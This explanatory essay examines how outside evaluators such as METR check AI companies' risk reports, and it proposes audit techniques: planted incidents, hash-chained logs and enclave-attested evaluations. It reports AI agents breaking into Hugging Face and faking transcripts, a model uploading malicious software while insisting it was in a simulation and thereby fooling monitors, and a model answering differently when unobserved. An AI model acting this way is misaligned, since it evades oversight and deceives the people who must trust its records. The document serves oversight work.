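METR learned of another problem only by asking. The Opus 4.6 report included a test of how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but, as an auditor would after finding an error in one test, slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

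### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August report. They had only the company's internal report, so they could not check its figures against any records. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and had agreed to it before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators.

Another METR team had much greater access to company records. The team, which had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To study whether AI was speeding up the company's research, the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let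 it use the company's models for free.

The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Its other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. When it included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. A reviewer with only the company's summary could not have discovered how much the answer depended on the method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

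Reviewers with access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report could see a caveat that was missing from the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

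The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the company's doubt about which side of the line it was on. Readers could not have inferred that doubt from the published text, and knowing about it could affect a decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

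METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

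These redactions were far more serious than those of 2025 by METR's own test of materiality. The secrecy may still have been justified, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could itself be dangerous. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, so they have to trust METR's judgement, much as a signer has to trust the safety team's.

### Four companies with a way out

In early 2026 METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very hard to shut down.

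Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. The executive summary does not explain how METR confirmed that these were the most capable models. To check this, a reviewer could obtain a list of recent checkpoints from the compute scheduler, with the company's benchmark scores for each, and ask engineers which model they use for their hardest work. This would be better evidence than a written assurance, which would be simpler to get but would again be the company's word. The engineers would probably know about a model in wide use, but they might not know about one that a small research team had finished training the week before.

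The companies had no right to approve the public report, though each decided which of its own non-public facts METR could include. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small corrections. It called these terms an improvement on earlier arrangements, but acknowledged that the exercise was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

One reason is that any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. Suppose six companies had joined such a review and the two with the worst results had left. Readers would see a report on four companies and might take it as a fair picture of the industry. If the two had openly refused to take part, readers would at least know that something was missing.

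METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed from the report without a note. METR did not say what the specific edits were. An auditor looks for edits like these when she compares drafts of an evaluation summary.

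### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited three outsiders to study how the agents had reasoned and cooperated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI had them back for two days of questions about how staff had put the data together, and then for two more with a fuller set of transcripts, because they had told OpenAI that the earlier set was incomplete.

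By the end of the review, the reviewers had spoken with OpenAI staff and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. Like the METR team at Anthropic, they took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models. They valued their use of OpenAI's models at roughly $400,000.

The fuller data changed the investigators' conclusions. Until the last visit, they had thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of a project. It was actually part of the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Greenblatt later wrote that their understanding of the agents' overall aims had "shifted greatly" during that visit. If OpenAI had refused the extra days, the investigators would have published a less accurate account, and nobody outside the company could have corrected it.

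The investigators could draw their own samples from the data they had. For example, they picked 30 agent runs at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this organiser. But they could not sample everything OpenAI held. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the analysis covered only the roughly 1,200 that had used the message board. The investigators acknowledged that it still missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

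An auditor could have used the message board to look for missing transcripts. Every agent that posted there should have a transcript, so a name without one would suggest that a transcript was missing. Matching them would be slow because the agents chose their own names and sometimes wrote them differently, but it would not depend on OpenAI's own list of relevant runs.

OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier message boards and whatever the agents did afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists other subjects outside the agreement: how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how good OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were. The investigators therefore did not examine why staff decided to restart the tests on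 7 July, which was probably the most important decision in the case.

OpenAI used the outside reviewers' findings in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The reviewers did not see the report before OpenAI published it and had not agreed to check it, so their involvement does not guarantee that OpenAI's account is right.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, but it had agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in a private version for OpenAI. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the omissions noted in the text.

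### The critics' case

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that the company chose both the investigators and what they saw. The three investigators had six days and more material than they could possibly read. They had no access to the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, so they could not test how it behaved under different conditions. The AI models they relied on to analyse the transcripts included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that this method would fail completely if the models were scheming together.

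The investigators had made several of these points themselves. They described their AI analysts as often unreliable. They also wrote that they knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, and that this influenced some of their decisions. They stood by their conclusions, and Cotra said publicly that society should not have to rely on companies volunteering for such investigations.

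The investigators established a good deal about what the agents did, some of it embarrassing to OpenAI, and their limited access doesn't make those findings false. Limited access would be a much stronger objection if they had claimed to show that the company's records were complete, but they made no such claim.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues more broadly that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

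METR has one advantage over accountants, because companies pay their auditors, while METR took no fee for its work at Anthropic or OpenAI. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor over an unwelcome report. METR knows this when it decides which redactions to contest.

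In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), an essay written in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. This is true of a claim such as "the risk is very low", but less true of the facts offered in support. Auditors can check a statement that 16 employees said no, or that a scan covered every training environment. METR found problems with both statements without settling how to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

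### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor trusts much of the information the company supplies. At higher levels, auditors get more access, work over a longer period and trust the company less. The highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

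At the first level, an auditor can check whether the documents she receives agree with one another, but she will seldom be able to tell what is missing from them. At the second level, she can realistically test for completeness if her access to non-public information includes the compute scheduler, the ticketing system and staff who can explain them. These tests would still depend on nobody having altered the records. To rule out alterations, she would need the protections against deception that belong to the top two levels.

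Most of METR's reviews seem closest to the first level. The 11 weeks at Anthropic went further, and the company's newer arrangement may go further still. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October 2026, six METR staff began to receive access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, along with company computers and desks. It also reports that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

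Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators could make it harder for a company to quietly drop a critical one. The arrangement follows a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

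Employee-like access would let METR find records that nobody thought to hand over. METR may not use the access that way, because six people working full-time on large questions about risk will have little time to match job lists to test logs.

### What the law lets an outsider demand

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not require audits or give independent reviewers a right to inspect a company's logs.

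Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The definition is narrow and covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident;
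- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The law would almost certainly not require a company to report the false tip to the Philadelphia police or the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, since nobody is known to have come to harm. The break-in at Hugging Face is less clear. The agents faked parts of their transcripts, but the investigators found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A company could therefore report every incident the law requires and still tell the state about few or none of the events described in the previous section. An auditor should not use the state's list to check a company's incident register.

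The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents, evaluating models itself or through independent experts it appoints, and fining companies that refuse. The Commission could use these powers to obtain the records behind a sign-off file, but an outside reviewer such as METR cannot use them unless the Commission appoints it.

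The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in the United States, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Until something like it passes, most outsiders can only ask companies for information. Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic with a good question about how complete its incident search was, but a single member of Congress cannot compel an answer.

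### Which reviews reached the records

All of these reviews tested arguments. They differ in how far they also tested the information beneath them.

| Review | Who chose the material | Information tested beneath the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic, then METR through questions | A few facts, mainly through the checklist and follow-up |
| Claude Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Anthropic, then METR through questions | The staff survey and several experiments |
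| Anthropic's research automation section, May 2026 | Mainly Anthropic | The survey count |
| Four companies, early 2026 | The companies | The models' abilities, through METR's own evaluations |
| Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic | None beyond the internal report |
| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic and METR, within limits on access | Benchmark data, which METR analysed again |
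| OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | OpenAI, which added data on request | Transcripts and messages in an agreed period |

The last two reviews went deepest, and both produced findings that a review of the company's summary would have missed. But both investigated particular subjects, and neither team traced records from a source outside the safety team's control into a file that a release committee had used.

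The closest thing to such a test happened almost by accident. Anthropic staff found the fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR, which had not yet examined them. The company recounted the records because it had to assemble them for an outsider.

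## Technical checks on the whole record

Outside reviewers with a small staff and a few weeks have to sample the record. If two of 10,000 dismissed alerts are real incidents, an auditor who reads 299 of them has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing either one. An AI model can read all 10,000, and engineers can store them so that any later change is visible. Hardware can also provide evidence that a model got the score reported for a test.

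### Asking a model what the draft left out

Before publishing its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal Slack channels, documents and code. According to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew, left things out or hid more than necessary. The review took Claude 24 minutes, and Anthropic included it in the report.

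Few outside reviewers could have answered that question. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the misalignment chapter of the same report, had no internal records to compare it with.

Claude first declared a conflict of interest, since it was a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models. It called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. Part of the text was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The report relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but that mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also fully redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a version without the sensitive details.

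The leak matters because a model trained on a test may behave well on it and badly elsewhere. Claude also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating, which readers could not have learned from the rating alone.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the leak and the reassuring passage would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it published the report without doing so.

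The criticisms are more useful than the praise because a person can check each one by opening the records it refers to, whereas "largely faithful" covers only what Claude read in 24 minutes. An auditor would want a list of the searches Claude ran and the documents it opened. She would also want to know whether Claude could reach restricted channels, where the most sensitive incidents are likely to be.

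Another reason for caution about this reviewer is that, less than a month later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on evaluations of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. When staff questioned Mythos 5 about its part in one of the break-ins described earlier, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. That doesn't show that its review of the risk report was biased, and three published criticisms are some evidence that it wasn't. A company could easily check by asking for the review twice, once for publication and once in confidence, and comparing the two. It could also give the same task to another developer's model, which might notice problems that Claude misses, if it were willing to let that model read its records.

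### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for evaluations that had reached the internet covered far more material but had a narrower purpose. The 481 million transcripts included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and logs from subagents, which a model starts to do part of a job. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that contained web addresses or similar traces, and found the four known incidents but no others of similar or greater severity.

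Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, wrote that finding the four incidents had required this scan. But according to Anthropic, staff had already found all four, and the larger scan was a check for more. The scan's result covers only incidents of "similar or greater severity", and in October Anthropic disclosed several less serious cases of models taking unintended actions on real websites.

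A transcript mainly records what a model wrote and what its tools returned, so auditors can also check other records, such as network logs, for contact with the internet. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had noticed unexpected outgoing traffic from the test environments before 23 July, when Anthropic began its review. He also asked whether the company had collected network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". In August he had already asked Anthropic about unusual activity, and he complained that its reply did not address the question.

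Auditors can usefully ask who is responsible for reading the network log, because a company can keep a complete one for years without anyone looking at it. For a test environment that should have no internet connection, checking the log is much simpler than reading transcripts, because any successful connection to an outside address is a fault. The check also doesn't depend on how the model explained its actions.

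Those explanations can mislead a search. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious software package to a real public site. In July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Staff also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, but these missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that nothing real was at stake.

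Anthropic plans to extend this kind of search by collecting logs of all critical AI development activity and having AI analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models, according to a passage quoted by thezvi. It aims to finish this by the time its models reach its threshold for automating AI research. Thezvi thinks the company is not close to completing its planned measures and that they would not be enough anyway. A signer will need to know how many real problems the resulting system misses.

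### Measuring a search with planted records

An auditor can test a search directly by hiding known problems in the record and counting how many the search finds. Suppose she takes a copy of a company's transcripts, adds 50 in which a model gets onto the internet, and keeps the list secret from the people running the search. They find 40, or 80 per cent of the planted incidents. With only 50 planted, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 66 to 90 per cent.

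She can use the detection rate to correct a count. If the same search finds 12 real incidents, the best estimate of the total is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15, so about three are still missing. At the ends of the interval, the estimate would be 18 or 13.

The rate is even more useful when a search finds nothing. If the search catches each incident independently with probability d, the chance that it misses all k incidents is (1 − d)ᵏ.

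| Real incidents in the record | Chance of finding none if d is 80% | Chance of finding none if d is 66% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 34% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 1% | 4% |

An empty result from this search is good evidence against three or more incidents, but it leaves a real chance of one. The calculation is too optimistic if the incidents share a feature, such as an unusual log format, that would make the search miss all of them.

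The auditor has to plant the incidents before any filtering. Suppose she plants 50, a software filter passes 45 of them to a model, and the model flags 40. Her detection rate is 80 per cent, but she would have measured 89 per cent if she had planted incidents only among the transcripts that reached the model. She should also record the losses at each step, because a filter that saves reviewers a lot of time may discard much of what they are looking for. In Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude, according to thezvi, a later filtering step cut false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases lost most of the real problems. Removing that step would leave reviewers with too many false alarms, but the company could have people read a random sample of what the step discards.

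The four known incidents were a small test of this kind for Anthropic's search, but they were very similar. All came from the same partner's evaluations, and each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which gave the model plenty of time to leave internet addresses in its transcript. A model that submits a single web form during an unrelated task leaves much less for a filter to find.

Staff also tested some of Anthropic's safeguards on the three incidents they had studied in depth. Anthropic found that the filters that check Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks would have blocked all three, and that the classifiers that stop dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. Blocking two out of three is consistent with a true block rate anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent. These tests can reveal a weakness, as they did with the monitors that accepted Mythos 5's claims, but the company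 would need many more cases to estimate how often a safeguard works.

### Why planted incidents may be too easy

People who write fake incidents tend to write the kind they can imagine, and the people who designed the search probably imagined the same kind. Real incidents can be stranger. Before July 2026, someone planting a fake break-in might well have had the model announce that it was attacking a real company, rather than argue for hours that the real internet was a simulation.

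The mix of obvious and subtle incidents also affects the rate. Suppose 30 of the auditor's 50 planted incidents are obvious and the search finds them all, while the other 20 are subtle and it finds 10. The overall rate is 80 per cent, but if four out of five real incidents are subtle, the search will catch only about 60 per cent of all real incidents. She should therefore report the two rates separately and explain how she decided which incidents were subtle.

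If she makes the planted incidents unusually devious, she can get the opposite error. They may also look artificial, with the wrong dates or a style that doesn't match the surrounding transcripts, and a model could flag them for that reason alone. It helps to adapt real incidents, including some from other companies, and to have them written by people who don't know how the search works. Some should be long and dull, with one bad action near the end.

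Auditors can also ask someone to try to defeat the search. According to thezvi, a METR staff member did this with Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. This kind of test shows what a determined opponent could get past the monitoring, whereas planting incidents measures how often the monitoring catches ordinary ones.

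Anthropic could also use planted errors to test Claude's review of a risk report. Staff would remove a serious incident from one copy of the draft, soften a caveat in another and leave a third unchanged, then have Claude review each in a separate session. Claude's verdict that a report is "largely faithful" would be much stronger evidence if Claude had noticed eight of ten such changes than if it had noticed two.

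### Logs that reveal later changes

Even a perfect search is little help if somebody has already edited the record. Engineers can detect edits with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. With a good modern hash function, changing one character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The fingerprints used earlier to compare model versions work the same way.

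In a hash chain, the code for each log entry also depends on the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its code, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that one text is joined to the next. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀. In this invented example, someone changes a score from 32 per cent to 12 per cent after the log is complete. The codes have only four characters so that they are easy to read; a common hash function would produce 64.

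| Entry | Original text | Original code | Text after the change | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 1 scored 14% | 7c1e | Run 1 scored 14% | 7c1e |
| 2 | Run 2 scored 32% | b904 | Run 2 scored 12% | e61d |
| 3 | Run 3 scored 13% | 52fa | Run 3 scored 13% | 09c7 |

The code for run 3 depends on the code for run 2, so it changes even though the text of run 3 does not. Deleting run 2 or swapping two entries would also change it.

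An engineer who can edit the whole log can also recalculate every code after the change, so the new chain will be consistent. The company therefore has to keep the latest code somewhere that engineer can't reach. If an outside auditor received "52fa" on the day of the third run, she will see that the log now ends in "09c7" and know that somebody altered it. The company can send her the code without showing her the log or revealing any test results.

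Sending codes more often protects the record better. With a weekly code, someone could rewrite up to a week of entries before the next code goes out. Frequent codes also help the auditor find an alteration. If Monday's code still matches and Tuesday's doesn't, the earliest changed entry dates from between the two.

The chain protects log entries whether or not they are true, including any false ones an AI agent sends. It also cannot supply entries that nobody made, such as the warnings missing from Anthropic's records for the eleven months when its filters were off. Anthropic's August report also describes unmonitored agents that deleted computing jobs. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), no monitoring record existed that could show why they did so.

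Engineers can reduce this problem by having the software write an entry, such as "0 of 25,000 messages flagged this hour", at fixed intervals even when nothing happens. If the logging fails, the entries stop, and an auditor can see the gap. She still can't see activity from a system that was never connected to the log.

### Proving which model produced a score

A log might record that a model scored 14 per cent, but the reader has to trust whoever ran the test. Attested evaluation replaces some of that trust with a signed statement from a secure part of a computer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for cases where the developer won't share the model's weights and the auditor won't share the test questions.

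The test runs in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. It works in five steps.

1. The enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. The secure chip calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and the fingerprint. Each now knows which program is running before handing over anything secret.
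3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave takes fingerprints of the model and the test, runs the test and calculates one overall score.
5. It signs a statement that ties the score to both fingerprints and publishes the statement in a public log.

A customer can later ask for a signed statement that an answer came from the model with that score. None of the companies Abraham and Bucknall examined offered outsiders this kind of check. The method also catches honest mistakes, such as reporting an older checkpoint's score as the new model's.

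Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. Their enclave ran on Amazon's cloud service and used ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. It had so little memory that they had to compress the model to four bits per weight.

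| | Enclave | Ordinary processor with the same number of cores | GPU, without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and adding the enclave roughly doubled that.

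Speed would have been a bigger obstacle for long tests. In the invented cyberattack evaluation described earlier, a model made 800 attempts. If each attempt produced 100,000 tokens, one enclave at this speed would need about 500 days, compared with less than five days on the GPU. The enclave would cost about $4,600, which a developer could easily afford, and the developer could save time by running many enclaves at once. But frontier models are far larger than this one and would not have fitted in the enclave.

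These costs come from a 2025 prototype, so they are a poor guide to what a company would pay now. Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished system on GPUs with built-in enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary testing. At the time, such enclaves could not span several GPUs, which ruled out testing the largest models.

The model scored 7.5 points lower in the enclave than on the GPU, partly because it had been compressed. A drop like this is a nuisance on a test of general knowledge, but on a test of dangerous abilities it could put a model below a threshold that the full version would exceed. Cheaper hardware would solve the compression problem. The prototype can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike.

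### What the signature depends on

The reader has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have also found attacks on enclaves, including some that observe side effects such as timing. A developer could run the test on hardware from several makers, so that readers could rely on whichever they trusted. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this would put the weights and questions in more places, and one broken enclave would be enough to leak them.

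With cryptographic proofs, auditors don't have to rely on a chip maker. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint gave a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as "orders of magnitude slower", so in 2025 it was even less practical for long evaluations.

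Both methods prove only that a particular calculation took place, and a signer wants to know more than that. If the scoring program rejects correct answers because they use different units, the enclave will sign a score that is too low. The prototype releases only the overall score, so an auditor can't regrade the transcripts to find such mistakes. A better design for safety tests would also save the transcripts in encrypted form and include their fingerprint in the signed statement. To support a claim about a finished product, the statement would have to cover the product's system prompt and filters as well as its weights. Even then, the signature couldn't show whether the model performed as well as it could during the test.

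### The runs without a certificate

A developer could also run an attested evaluation several times and publish only the most favourable statement. In the earlier example, a developer that did five runs had a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one score below the danger threshold, although the model's true average was above it. If the runs were attested, the statement for that score would still be genuine, because its content does not depend on how many other runs took place.

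The enclave can make this harder by publishing a numbered log entry before each test starts. If the developer then withholds a bad score, the log shows a test that started but has no result, and a signer can ask what happened to it. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor can also count the runs herself, because she has to send her questions to a fresh enclave for each one. If she insists on taking part every time and keeps the questions secret, the developer can't practise on them privately.

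Neither arrangement covers tests that the developer runs on its own machines with its own questions, which are probably the great majority. For these, the auditor still has to compare the compute scheduler's list of jobs with the results in the file.
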